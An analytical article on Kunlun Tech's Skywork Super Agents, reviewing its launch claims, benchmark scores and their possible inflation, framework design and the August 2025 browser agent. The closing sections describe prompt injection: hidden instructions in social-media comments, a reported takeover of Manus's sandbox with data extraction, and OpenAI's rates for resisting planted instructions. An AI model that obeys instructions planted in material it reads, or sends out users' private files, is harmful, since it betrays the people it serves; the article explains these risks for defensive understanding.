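# Skywork Super Agents: Kunlun Tech's deep research and office agents

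## What Skywork Super Agents offered at its launch in May 2025

Skywork Super Agents is a commercial AI service that searches the web and turns a short written request into a document, a slide deck, a spreadsheet, a web page or a podcast. It belongs to Kunlun Tech, a Beijing technology company listed in Shenzhen. Kunlun's Singapore unit, Skywork AI, launched the service worldwide on 22 May 2025. In China it is called Tiangong Super Agent (天工超级智能体), and elsewhere the name is usually shortened to Skywork.

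In this field, an agent is a language model that uses tools to work toward a goal in several steps. It may search, open a web page or run code, and each result shapes the next step. People disagree about how much human help an agent can have. China Daily (2025) described agents as systems that perform tasks "without human intervention", a stricter standard than Skywork's design aims for.

Deep research is a task in which an agent searches many sources over several rounds and then writes a report with references. Deep Research, with capital letters, refers here to the OpenAI product of that name.

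### OpenAI Deep Research and Manus in spring 2025

Skywork AI measured its new service against two products, both only a few months old.

OpenAI added Deep Research to ChatGPT on 2 February 2025. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised that the agent would do "in tens of minutes what would take a human many hours". The user typed a question, and the agent planned a series of searches, backtracking when new information required it. A sidebar summarized the steps, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT can now perform comprehensive research for its users* (2025). The agent then produced a written report in the chat window. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Launches Research Analysis AI Agent* noted that embedded images and charts were still to come.

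OpenAI first offered the tool only on its $200-a-month Pro plan, with 100 queries a month. It opened the tool to all subscribers of the cheaper Plus plan on 25 February, and an update that spring added a lightweight version and gave free users five queries.

Manus, from the Beijing startup Butterfly Effect, appeared in early March 2025 and had a wider scope. The investment research firm Sacra describes a later version as working on a virtual computer in the cloud with a browser, a code interpreter and office programs. In the launch demonstration, which Pandaily's *Chinese Team Unveils AI Agent, Manus* covered, Manus unzipped a folder of 15 résumés, read them page by page and noted the key facts about each candidate for an engineering job. Shine's *A 'DeepSeek moment for AI agents' as China launches Manus* reports that Manus produced a complex financial analysis in 20 minutes while Yu Yi,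 a technology investor, only watched. A company demo and one enthusiast's trial show what Manus could do at its best, but not how often it succeeded.

Manus began as an invitation-only test, and invitation codes soon sold for 400 yuan ($55) or more. The asking price at one point reached 100,000 yuan, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI agent Manus opens registration for free*. The invitation-only phase ended before Skywork launched. Entrepreneur India's *China’s Manus AI Emerges as White-Collar Taskmaster* (2025), dated 14 May, already described Manus as open to the public. New users got a one-time 1,000 credits and 300 more each day. In earlier trials, an article of several thousand Chinese characters had used about 200 credits, so the daily allowance covered roughly one such article.

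### The launch of 22 May 2025

Skywork AI emphasized in its launch release (2025) that anyone could register at once, without an invitation code. This was convenient, but it no longer distinguished Skywork from Manus, which had dropped its codes at least eight days earlier.

Skywork AI sold five "expert agents", one each for documents, slides, spreadsheets, web pages and podcasts, whereas Manus offered one agent for everything. A sixth, general agent made images, posters, music, videos, audiobooks and illustrated books. The document, slide and spreadsheet agents had the deep research function and were the core of the product, since they produced the kinds of files that office staff work on every day. The podcast agent worked only in English at launch.

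In the release, Skywork AI credits the general agent's abilities to "dozens of MCPs (Multimodal Creative Processors)", but MCP normally stands for Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools and data. The normal meaning does fit later in the release, where Skywork AI offers developers its document, slide and sheet functions through "the MCP". Most likely, the general agent calls on dozens of separate tools for pictures, video, music and speech, and someone in marketing guessed what the abbreviation stood for.

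The publicity also mixes claims about the product with claims about the technology around it. Skywork AI had trained its own search model and released an open-source framework for building research agents. The press release opens with a first place on the GAIA benchmark, but that result is for the framework and does not measure the documents that customers receive.

### One request from start to finish

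Skywork AI illustrated the documents agent with a report for someone who plans to start a company making wearable health monitors for pets. The fuller version of the request was for a study of market growth that covered key trends, growth drivers and challenges, with supporting data wherever possible. The charts were to include line graphs, bar charts, a timeline and radar charts, mostly in blue and green. The release contains no log of this job, so the steps after the request are the ones Skywork AI described for tasks in general.

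The user first gets a "Clarification Card", a short form with blanks and multiple-choice questions about the purpose, context and limits of the task. For the pet report, the questions might cover which countries to include, or whether the reader is an investor or an engineer. Skywork turns the answers into a to-do list, which the user confirms before work starts.

The agent then works alone, searching the web with a model that Skywork AI trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. It can also draw on a "personal knowledge base" of the user's material, much as Google's NotebookLM does. Each base holds up to 50 items, including PDFs, slides, spreadsheets, audio recordings and links, and a user can keep several. A founder with sales figures or interview recordings could put them there once and reuse them for the report, a slide deck and a podcast.

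The draft includes charts and references. Users can follow a statement back to its source passage with "source tracing". They can also edit the text online and export it. Skywork AI named PPTX and PDF as export formats for slides and XLS for tables.

Source tracing did not fully cover charts at launch. The release promises traceable references for every piece of content from the documents, slides and sheets agents. But in Skywork's launch text on Product Hunt, a site where makers announce new software, a co-founder listed "chart source tracing to verify every data point" among the features due in the following weeks. This gap matters for the pet report, which is largely charts. Its owner could trace a sentence about market growth to a source but could not yet check every point on a line graph in the same way. Even with a reference, somebody still has to open the source and see whether it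 supports the claim.

The user approves the plan at the start and checks the sources at the end, while the agent handles everything in between. As with OpenAI Deep Research, the user doesn't pick the search terms, choose the pages or outline the report. This autonomy is narrower in scope than that of Manus, whose makers presented it as an agent that carries a task from idea to result. The résumé task, for example, involved handling files as well as finding and writing up information.

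Skywork AI said that it had pioneered the clarification step. This is hard to accept as stated, because OpenAI's tool already used "interactive questioning", as Brodsky reported in *OpenAI’s deep research aims to outthink analysts*. Skywork AI may fairly claim credit for the form, with its ready-made choices and a list to sign off. The design is sensible, because a minute of questions can keep an agent from misreading the request and wasting its whole run. It also means that users had to make a request, fill in a form and confirm it, although the advertising promised "one click".

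### "8 hours of work in 8 minutes" and "10× more sources"

In the release, Skywork AI promises to get eight hours of work done in eight minutes. The company published no method for this figure. The release includes no specific task, timed runs or comparison with people doing the same job. Its only footnote is about the benchmark scores.

Eight minutes is a plausible running time. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026), a benchmark of everyday tasks for agents, measured Manus at 500 seconds and its competitor Genspark at 484, both a little over eight minutes. Those are later versions of other products, but they suggest that Skywork AI's number was ordinary for this kind of tool. The eight-hour figure is unsupported. A fair comparison would also include the time a user spends filling in the form, checking references and fixing errors. For a market study that somebody will stake money on, the checking could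 easily take longer than the run.

According to the Product Hunt text, the agents explore "10× more sources" than "rivals". This claim can't be tested because the text doesn't name the rivals or define a source, which could be a search result, a page the agent opened, or a work cited in the final report.

Even a true tenfold lead would be weak evidence of quality. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) scored research agents separately on how many valid citations their reports contained and how accurate those citations were. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research had by far the most valid citations, averaging 111 per report, but both it and OpenAI Deep Research cited sources notably less accurately than Perplexity's agent.

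### Outside tests of the finished work

The available independent evidence is about slides. Three groups of researchers published comparisons in 2026 that include Kunlun's slide agent. They tested later versions than the one that went on sale in May 2025, so their results are only indirect evidence about the product at launch.

*PresentBench* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 238 tasks, each with background material and detailed instructions on what the slide deck must contain. For each task, a language model answered a checklist of about 54 yes-or-no questions, plus one for every slide on whether its content came from the background material. The total score is the average of five part-scores out of 100. Kunlun's entry was its Chinese service, Tiangong, which may differ from the international one. Tiangong came third with 54.7, behind NotebookLM at 62.5 and Manus at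 57.8.

The part-scores are more informative than the total. Tiangong scored highest of the eight for completeness (68.8), meaning that its decks contained the sections and points the instructions called for. It scored second lowest for fidelity to the source material (34.3). This may be partly due to the product's design, because an agent built to search the web will tend to add outside facts, and the test counted any new detail as an error, even if it was true. But the instructions expressly forbade outside material, so a user who wanted a deck based on one document would still have reason to complain.

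*UniPPTBench* (Zhao, Pang et al., 2026) tested the international product on 126 tasks with varied inputs. A language model scored each deck out of 10, and people also ranked the decks.

| Input | Tasks | Skywork's score | Manus's score | Skywork's rank among people | Manus's rank among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, vague prompt | 27 | 8.40 | 9.40 | 5th of 8 | 2nd |
| One long document | 32 | 6.37 | 9.04 | 3rd of 9 | 1st |
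| Document with figures and charts | 48 | 7.20 | 7.78 | 6th of 9 | 2nd |
| Several documents | 19 | 6.50 | 8.16 | 5th of 7 | 1st |

Skywork did best with vague prompts, like the one in its advertising, where a single line about tourism in Iceland produces a slide deck. It did worse when the user supplied the content. For long documents, which averaged 128 pages, the evaluators checked the statements on the slides against the source. Skywork scored 3.83 for faithfulness, close to NotebookLM's 3.88 but well below Manus at 6.26 and Kimi, a Chinese competitor, at 8.28. For illustrated documents, Skywork scored 2.17 for matching its claims to the figures that should support them, compared with 8.83 for NotebookLM.

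The two studies differ on coverage. Tiangong led on completeness in the first, but in the second Skywork captured few of a long document's key points (5.11, against 9.55 for Manus). This is probably because Chen and colleagues listed the required points for every section, whereas in the second study the agent had to decide what mattered in a 128-page report. If so, the product is good at following a detailed plan but poor at making one from a long text, and the to-do list at the start would be more valuable than it looks.

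People ranked Skywork third on long documents, even though its faithfulness there was second worst of nine. Chen and colleagues found something similar in their own user study. Their volunteers took about three minutes to rank five decks, too little time to check facts, and the automatic scores agreed better with the human rankings when fidelity was left out. A polished deck with errors can please a hurried reader, which is a risk for anyone who forwards one without reading it.

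The best evidence on the slides' appearance and later editing comes from Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SlidesGen-Bench*. They gave nine products or product modes 189 source documents and tested content by having a language model answer quiz questions from the slides alone. The model answered 81.3% of questions correctly using slides from Skywork's standard mode, almost exactly the average. A newer mode, which makes each slide with an image generator, scored 83.8% and ranked first for appearance.

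Slides made in the better-looking picture mode are harder to edit. Yang and colleagues graded editability from level 0, a static image, to level 5. The picture mode reached level 1, and the standard mode reached level 2, as did most competitors. At level 2 the text is editable, but the file has no master layout, so users have to change the design of each slide by hand. The charts are made of shapes with no data behind them. Skywork AI had said at launch that users could "freely customize all content" with the edit button. That may be true of a slide's wording in the online editor, but anyone who wants to correct a number in a bar chart after exporting the file to PowerPoint will have to redraw the bar.

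Comparable evidence seems to be missing for the documents agent, the centrepiece of the launch. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) compared nine commercial research tools, but Skywork was not one of them. It collected 100 reports from each tool and had Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro grade them out of 10. Google's own tool came first with 8.51, a result that calls for some caution because a Google model did the grading. OpenAI's tool got 7.28 and Manus 5.95. Skywork AI's statement that its research performs "on par with OpenAI's" is therefore based on benchmarks of short factual answers, and nobody appears to have published a blind comparison of the reports.

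## The GAIA score and how it was obtained

Skywork AI's main evidence for its research ability was a score of 82.42 on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. In its launch release, the company called this the top result as of 10 May 2025, ahead of OpenAI Deep Research and Manus. The company obtained the score with its open-source framework, not with the service that went on sale twelve days later.

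### What GAIA asks

Researchers from Meta, Hugging Face and the AutoGPT project published GAIA, a set of 466 questions, in November 2023. They wanted questions that people find simple but tedious, and that a language model can't answer from memory (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, *GAIA*, 2023). Their human testers got 92% right, and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%.

The questions fall into three levels, based on how many steps and tools their writers needed to answer them. Level 1 takes at most one tool and about five steps. One example asks how many patients enrolled in a clinical trial, according to a US government website. Level 2 takes roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 has no limit on steps or tools. One Level 3 question starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts, one of whom looks much smaller than the other. The assistant must identify the smaller one, find the astronaut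 group that person belonged to, and work out which member spent the least time in space and how long that was, to the minute.

Every GAIA question has one short correct answer, and a program checks for a near-exact match. This makes scoring quick and objective, but the score doesn't reflect how the assistant reached the answer. Mialon and colleagues acknowledged that real users ask vaguer questions and that a useful assistant would cite its sources, but left both for future work. Skywork's clarification form is meant to handle vague requests and its source tracing to show where information came from, so GAIA doesn't measure how well either works.

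The benchmark has a validation set of 165 questions with published answers, which developers can use to check their work, and a test set of 301 questions whose answers the organizers keep private. Skywork AI didn't specify in its release which set it used, but the framework's README file, *DeepResearchAgent* (2025), links the 10 May result to the validation set.

### The system that took the test

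*AgentOrchestra* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) described the DeepResearchAgent framework in June 2025, about four weeks after the product launch. The framework's developers started from smolagents, a software library by the AI company Hugging Face, and reorganized the code so that several agents could work at the same time.

A planning agent receives the question and writes a step-by-step plan that assigns the work to three sub-agents:

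- The browser agent operates a web browser. It can search, click, type, scroll, and open PDFs and videos.
- The deep researcher searches the web in several rounds, collects what is new in each round, and summarizes the findings. It can also look up old versions of pages in the Wayback Machine, an internet archive.
- The deep analyzer handles files and calculations. It gives the same material to several language models and has another model compare their answers.

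For a question about the web, the planning agent tries the browser agent first and turns to the deep researcher if that fails. It passes on the original question word for word, so that no sub-agent works from a garbled version. After each step, it checks the result, then stops, continues or changes the plan.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer depends on a number in a PDF table. The browser agent finds the document, the analyzer reads the table and does any calculation, and the planning agent assembles the answer. An ordinary text search would probably miss the number, since it may appear only in that table.

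One of their recorded runs shows why a second agent can help even with a trivial step. The task was to count the Es in a phrase shown at a given moment in a YouTube video. The browser agent found the phrase, "EPISODE SELECT", but counted six Es. The analyzer recounted and got the correct answer, four.

The planning agent's instructions also show that the developers set up the system for benchmarks. In them, the developers tell the agent that "the answer does exist" and that failure "will not be tolerated". This is sensible on GAIA, where every question has an answer and a blank scores nothing, but it would be bad in a market study, where the honest finding is sometimes that nobody has published the figure.

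The base models, which do the reasoning inside the agents, all came from American companies. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the planning and research, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 controlled the browser, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did the analysis. Skywork AI's own deep research model was not among them, although the company advertises it in the release just before the GAIA score.

The score of 82.42 therefore measures an open framework running on other companies' models, not Skywork AI's model or product. Manus AI (2025), by contrast, said it tested its agent in its production configuration. OpenAI tested the model behind Deep Research, a version of o3. The Skywork AI framework that outscored Deep Research ran partly on OpenAI's models, including GPT-4.1, which came out two months after Deep Research.

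### The result by level

Zhang and colleagues broke the scores down by level. All three systems had one attempt per question, a measure known as pass@1.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearchAgent framework | 92.45 | 83.72 | 57.69 | 82.42 |
| Manus | 86.50 | 70.10 | 57.69 | 73.90 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 74.29 | 69.06 | 47.60 | 67.36 |

The validation set has 53 questions at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3. The framework's percentages correspond to 49, 72 and 15 correct answers, for a total of 136 out of 165. With so few questions, the standard error is √(0.824 × 0.176 / 165), or about 3 percentage points, so a similar set of new questions could easily have produced a score between 77 and 88.

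Manus's average doesn't quite match its level scores, which give about 73.4, or 121 correct answers, when weighted by the number of questions at each level. That puts the framework about 15 questions ahead of Manus, about three at Level 1 and twelve at Level 2. This lead is probably too large to be luck, and the lead over OpenAI is even larger.

On Level 3, the hardest level, the framework and Manus both answered 15 of 26 questions correctly. One question there is worth almost four points, so the tie doesn't prove that they were equally good, but Skywork AI had no measured advantage on the longest tasks. OpenAI also published a Deep Research score based on 64 attempts per question, with the most common answer taken as final. This raised Deep Research to 58.03 on Level 3, slightly above both rivals, but its overall average rose only to 72.57, still ten points behind the framework.

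### Published answers

The main weakness of the 82.42 score is that the validation set's answers are public, so an agent that searches the web may come across them during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this search-time contamination and warns that it can inflate scores even on a benchmark that was clean when published.

Before Skywork AI took the test, OpenAI had reported in a footnote to its February 2025 results that GAIA answers were "widely leaked online" and that it had blocked several websites for this reason. Skywork AI mentions no such precaution in its release or README. If it took none, its framework had an advantage over OpenAI's system in the comparison. There is no evidence that the framework copied answers, but only a check of the full run records could rule it out. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) reports such a check on 803 stored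 runs of its own agent, and still does not present its validation score as a leaderboard claim.

Public answers also let developers see which questions their system got wrong, find out why, and fix those failures before the next run. Even without cheating, this can raise the score above what the system would get on new questions. The method in *Agent KB* (2025) goes further and uses the correct answers as feedback between attempts. *Agent KB* gives this as one reason for using the validation set, and the other is that most earlier frameworks had reported validation scores too.

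*JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025), a report by a team at the Chinese retailer JD.com, gives a rough idea of the inflation. Its framework scored 75.2 on the validation set and 67.1 on the test set. Chance may explain some of the eight-point gap, but GAIA's difficulty levels can't, because the two sets have almost the same mix of them. With a similar drop, Skywork's 82.42 would become about 74.

Manus and OpenAI would probably have lost points on the test set as well. OpenAI didn't name its question set, but weighting its level scores by the number of validation questions at each level gives exactly its reported average of 67.36, which suggests it used the validation set. The test set's weights give 67.18. The ranking of the three systems is therefore more believable than any one score. By July 2026, GAIA's organizers had closed the validation leaderboard "as it was no longer informative".

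### How much the framework contributes

The base models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it is unclear how much Skywork AI itself contributed to the score. Tests that hold the base model constant suggest that the framework can make a large difference.

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from AgentOrchestra, tested several frameworks on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting scored 49.09 on the validation set. OpenHands, a widely used agent platform, scored 66.06, and the paper's own framework scored 80.00. The true advantage may be smaller than 14 points, because developers have an interest in making their own system look good and OpenHands is mainly a programming tool.

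A Princeton University group, which had less at stake in any one company's result, ran 14 models in two frameworks, its own and one from Hugging Face, for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did the planning for Skywork AI, scored 64.24% in the Princeton framework and 35.76% in the Hugging Face one, both with its high reasoning setting, according to the project's results page, *GAIA Benchmark*. The best of all 23 runs scored 64.85%. Skywork AI's framework was not included, and no one seems to have independently reproduced its score of 82.42. If that score is sound, good engineering must account for much of it, because the same planning model did much worse in the other two frameworks.

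A GAIA score also depends on the base model and the search engine. When the JD.com team changed only the model in its framework, the validation score ranged from 55.8 with GPT-4.1 to 75.2 with Claude 4 Sonnet. With Google as the search engine the score was 75.2, and with Bing it was 58.8. A GAIA score therefore applies only to the combination of framework, models and search tools tested, and Skywork's customers had no assurance of getting the combination that scored 82.42.

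### SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Skywork AI also advertised a score of 94.5 on SimpleQA, an OpenAI benchmark of short factual questions. Zhang and colleagues reported 95.3 a few weeks later. Both scores are high partly because an agent with web access can look up the facts.

A less flattering result appears in the paper but not in the company's release, possibly because the test was not finished by then. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from more than 100 subjects, the framework scored 25.9, just below the 26.6 that OpenAI had published for Deep Research in February. The gap is too small to show that OpenAI's agent was better, but the near-tie fits the company's phrase "on par with OpenAI's" better than the large lead on GAIA does.

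### From 82.42 to 89.04

In August 2025, Skywork AI claimed the best result on GAIA's test set. Such a result would be stronger evidence than the launch score because the test answers are secret. The score behind the claim is hard to trace, but the 2026 version of AgentOrchestra reports 89.04 on the test set and 93.33 on the validation set. Its scores by level work out to 268 of 301 and 154 of 165 correct answers, respectively.

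This was a substantially different system. Gemini 3 Flash had replaced Claude, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in most roles, while GPT-4.1 still ran the browser agent, together with an OpenAI model for operating a computer. All the base models were again American. The framework had also gained a reporter agent, which merges the findings and tidies the references, and a tool generator, which writes a new tool when the system lacks a suitable one and saves it for later tasks. The generator made more than 50 tools during the evaluation, and the system reused about 30% of them.

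Zhang and colleagues measured what each addition contributed by starting with the planning agent alone and adding the others one at a time:

| Agents in use | Test score | Correct answers out of 301 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning agent only | 36.54 | 110 |
| Deep researcher added | 57.14 | 172 |
| Browser agent added | 72.76 | 219 |
| Deep analyzer added | 79.07 | 238 |
| Tool generator added | 89.04 | 268 |

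The first two additions gave the system access to the web and together account for 109 of the 158 extra correct answers, as one would expect on a benchmark where most questions require facts from websites. The tool generator helped most on the hardest questions, raising the Level 3 score from 61.22% to 81.63%, or from 30 to 40 correct answers out of 49.

The size of each step depends on the order in which the agents were added. The browser agent might have added more if it had come before the deep researcher, because either one is enough for some questions. The last step may also combine two changes, a larger line-up and self-revision. The score of 89.04 belongs to a variant that revises its own prompts, code and solutions based on earlier results, and Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the smaller line-ups could do this too. On the validation set, where they reported both variants, self-revision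 added six correct answers, raising the score from 89.70 to 93.33.

It is also unclear whether other systems would benefit as much from separate sub-agents. In the JD.com team's tests, a single agent with all the tools except the browser scored 71.5, slightly more than a planner with two specialists (70.3). Adding a browser agent lowered the score to 52.7 in one arrangement and 58.8 in another. Skywork AI's browser agent, by contrast, brought 47 more correct answers. An extra agent evidently helps only if it is reliable and the planner uses it at the right times.

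The 2026 system also improved on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 59.6, up from 25.9. It beat GPT-5.4 Pro (58.7) but trailed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (64.7). Most of the gain probably comes from better base models, since the new framework scored 55.2 even without self-revision and models in general had improved greatly by then.

On the test set, Zhang and colleagues now claimed a place "among the leading methods" rather than first place. In late July 2026, the top entry on GAIA's official leaderboard was from CustomGPT.ai, which sells AI agents to businesses. The entry, dated 3 June, scored 93.36%. In *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), the company reported 281 correct answers, 13 more than Skywork AI's framework, and a score above the 92% achieved by GAIA's original human testers. Like Skywork AI, it had built its framework around other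 companies' models. The project took fewer than six engineers five months and cost about $30,000.

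## The August 2025 version: web search, browser control and safeguards

Skywork AI (2025) launched Skywork Deep Research Agent v2 on 14 August 2025, twelve weeks after the product went on sale, and made its August claim about GAIA in the same announcement. The company called v2 the "core engine" of Skywork Super Agents, so the upgrade applied to the service customers use, whereas the launch score came from a separate framework. At launch, everyone could use research that reads images, but only invited testers could use the new browser agent. The company said v2 as a whole would "soon" reach all the deep research functions on the site.

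### Reading images as well as text

An agent that collects only text misses facts that appear only in images, such as those in a financial report's chart or a scientific paper's diagram. The new version fetches a web page's images along with its text, has several agents interpret the material in parallel, and writes a report with both text and images. For the report on pet health monitors, it could read a sales figure off a bar chart when the article's text doesn't give the number. It could also misread the bar, and Skywork AI published no test of how accurately v2 reads charts.

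Skywork AI called this the industry's first multimodal deep research agent and said that existing ones "rely exclusively on searching and scraping textual data". That was wrong, because ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had launched four weeks earlier, combined deep research with a browser that works from what is visible on the screen. Skywork AI's own framework had also read a phrase off a YouTube video in June.

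### The training outline

The company disclosed only a few lines about the training, in Skywork AI's README (2025) for v2. The developers generated artificial research questions in two stages, making them better, more varied and more complex as they went. They then used reinforcement learning to train the system on whole search tasks.

With this method, a hard question usually gives the model almost nothing to learn from. If only a correct final answer is rewarded and nearly every attempt fails, a promising search earns the same zero as a hopeless one. Skywork AI addressed this with "dense, clue-aware reward shaping", which presumably means partial credit for clues found along the way. If a question asked for the birthplace of an architect identified only by a demolished theatre and a prize, an attempt that found the theatre but not the architect would then earn some reward. The README also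 mentions "non-symmetric verification" without explaining it, but the phrase probably means that such answers are much easier to check than to find.

Skywork AI released no model weights or technical report with the README. It didn't name the base model or give its size, the number of training questions, or the amount of credit for each clue. Developers who wanted to use v2 in their own software had to apply by email, stating their institution and purpose. The company created the code repository on 13 August, and a copy from late December 2025 shows no changes after that day.

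Other developers of search agents disclosed more. *WebSailor-V2* names its base model, a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, and explains how its questions were built from a densely linked knowledge graph. Its developers used a simulator to refine their training method quickly and cheaply, then did the final training in a managed real-world environment. The agent scored 35.3% on BrowseComp, the benchmark that Skywork AI used to promote v2.

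*Skywork-R1V4* (Yifan Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) describes a separate 30-billion-parameter Skywork model that works with images and searches the web. Its developers trained it only on worked examples and criticized existing approaches for relying on "costly reinforcement learning", the method Skywork AI had advertised in August.

### BrowseComp and "parallel thinking"

OpenAI published BrowseComp in April 2025 to measure how well agents find information that is hard to locate on the web. An agent must return an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence in that answer, and the language model GPT-4o judges whether the answer is correct. Like GAIA, BrowseComp doesn't assess finished reports.

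Skywork v2 answered 27.8% of the questions correctly in its standard mode and 38.7% with "parallel thinking", in which it follows several lines of search at once. An agent that follows one line at a time can waste its whole run on a bad early guess. With several lines, one may start from a better clue, and the system can compare the results before it answers.

*W&D* distinguishes depth (more steps in sequence) from width (more tool calls at the same time). Another approach is to run the whole task several times and keep one answer. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) reports that running up to eight attempts at once and choosing the one in which the model expressed the most confidence raised its score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.6 to 44.4. Skywork AI didn't say how its own mode divides the work, how many parallel lines of work it runs or how it picks the answer.

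A simple calculation shows how much such a method could gain. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of success on every question, the attempts are independent, and the system always recognizes a correct answer. With *n* attempts, the expected score is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 0.278, two attempts would give 47.9% and four would give about 73%. Skywork's 38.7% is below even the two-attempt figure. If parallel thinking means two or more complete attempts, then either every attempt failed on many questions, or the system often chose a wrong answer over a correct one. Both are likely. Extra computing helps most with questions that an agent can solve some of the time, and does little for those it cannot solve.

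Skywork AI said that accuracy kept rising with more processing time. The extra searches also cost money, and the company didn't say which mode customers' requests would use. The standard mode failed on almost three-quarters of these questions.

### The claim of a record

Skywork AI called 38.7% "a new industry SOTA [state-of-the-art] record". In the README, the company compared v2 with xAI's Grok-4, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and GLM-4.5 from the Chinese company Zhipu. It reported a lead of 6.1 percentage points over Grok-4, the supposed previous record holder. That implies Grok-4 scored 32.6%, which is higher than v2's score in standard mode, so v2's lead depended entirely on parallel thinking.

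OpenAI's agents were missing from the comparison, and both had already scored higher:

| System | Date of result | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research, most computing | April 2025 | 51.5% |
| ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | 68.9% |
| Skywork v2, standard mode | 14 August 2025 | 27.8% |
| Skywork v2, parallel thinking | 14 August 2025 | 38.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 91.5% |

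The claim of an industry record was false when Skywork AI made it. ChatGPT agent was 30 points ahead and had been on sale for four weeks. The omission is unlikely to have been due to ignorance, because the README links to the BrowseComp paper, where OpenAI had published the Deep Research result. Skywork AI had also said in May that it had beaten Deep Research on GAIA.

Two points count in the company's favour. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that Deep Research's score ranged from about 10% with little computing to 51.5% with a great deal. Skywork AI didn't publish how much computing v2 used, so the two systems can't be compared on equal terms. The paper also suggests that OpenAI may have had an advantage because it developed its agent with the whole benchmark available, without setting aside separate questions for the test. But neither point supports Skywork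 AI's claim to a record, which was about the highest score rather than efficiency.

V2 was a specialized search agent running in a special mode, so its natural competitors were other search agents. The company might have meant a record among general-purpose models, which would explain why it compared v2 with Grok-4 and Claude.

By late 2026, Skywork's 38.7% was far behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 91.5% for that model, 90.8% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Steel.dev's leaderboard had GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.2% with four agents working in parallel, and AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model with open weights from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, at 84.0%. Working in parallel added less than two points to Sol's score, compared with almost eleven for Skywork, because so few questions remained unsolved.

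### The browser agent

The browser agent in the August release was designed mainly for social media. It reads posts on Xiaohongshu (a Chinese platform for lifestyle posts and shopping tips), Twitter and Instagram, interprets their images and videos, and judges the mood of the comments. It uses both a page's code and its appearance on screen. Someone planning the pet-monitor business could ask what owners complain about in existing devices and get a report with charts.

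It can also collect the most important images on a subject and publish them as a standalone website with one click, or suggest them to the document and slide agents. This is convenient for a mood board, but for a public site the user would have to find out who owns the photographs. Skywork AI didn't mention any check for rights or consent.

Skywork AI expected a full public release "soon" but gave no date, and it is unclear whether this agent ever left the test.

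It is also unclear how much the agent could do unattended. The release promises "seamless human-AI collaboration" but doesn't list the actions that need approval. The clarification card lets a user approve a research plan, which is not the same as approving each post, login or publication that follows. The only public action that Skywork AI described for this agent was putting a website online.

OpenAI was more specific about ChatGPT agent, which can log in to websites with the user's help, fill shopping carts, run code and repeat a task on a schedule. Much of this can happen while the user is away. But the agent asks permission before buying anything or sending an email, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. On sensitive sites such as email and banking, a "Watch Mode" pauses the agent if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation.

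*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a five-level scale of autonomy based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Its *ChatGPT Agent* entry rates that agent at levels 2 to 4, because the user can take over the browser at any time but the agent sometimes carries on when a question goes unanswered. Skywork AI doesn't describe its browser agent in enough detail for a comparable rating.

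Manus has the widest reach of the three. An incoming email, a message or another program can start a task with nobody at the screen, according to Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks*, which gives Manus's default defences 2 points out of 15. Adversa sells AI security services and has an interest in finding weaknesses, but it also cites independent research in which attackers took control of Manus's sandbox and extracted data without the user clicking anything.

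### Published safeguards

The attack on Manus was a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them. An agent that reads social media is an obvious target because anyone can write a comment. Skywork users can store private files in a knowledge base. If the browser agent had access to those files, a successful injection could make it post a client's sales figures on a public website.

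In the August release, Skywork AI addressed such risks only with the phrase "privacy protection and security compliance", at the end of a list of technical advances. It named no standard, described no mechanism and gave no test results. The README does not mention safety.

The company's researchers gave more detail about the open-source framework. In their June 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues described running actions with side effects in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage a bad command can do. The 2026 version adds a log of each run for auditing and keeps old versions of prompts and tools so that developers can restore them. Restoring a prompt doesn't undo actions such as sending an email, and the paper warns of leaked private data and irreversible actions. It recommends isolated, monitored use with human checks. This advice applies to developers who run the framework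 themselves, and Skywork AI didn't say whether the commercial product follows it.

OpenAI published system cards, which report a system's risks and safety tests, for Deep Research and ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives figures for the safeguards that Skywork AI only named. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in 99.9% to 100% of critical ones such as payments. It ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions planted in pages it viewed through its visual browser.

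The model did worse when an attack tried to make it fetch private data and send it out, resisting in only 67% of cases, compared with 75% for an earlier OpenAI browsing agent based on o3. These tests excluded the monitors and filters around the model. OpenAI also switched off the agent's memory at launch and restricted its network access so that a successful attack would have less to steal and fewer ways to send it out. Outside security firms tried to break the system before release.

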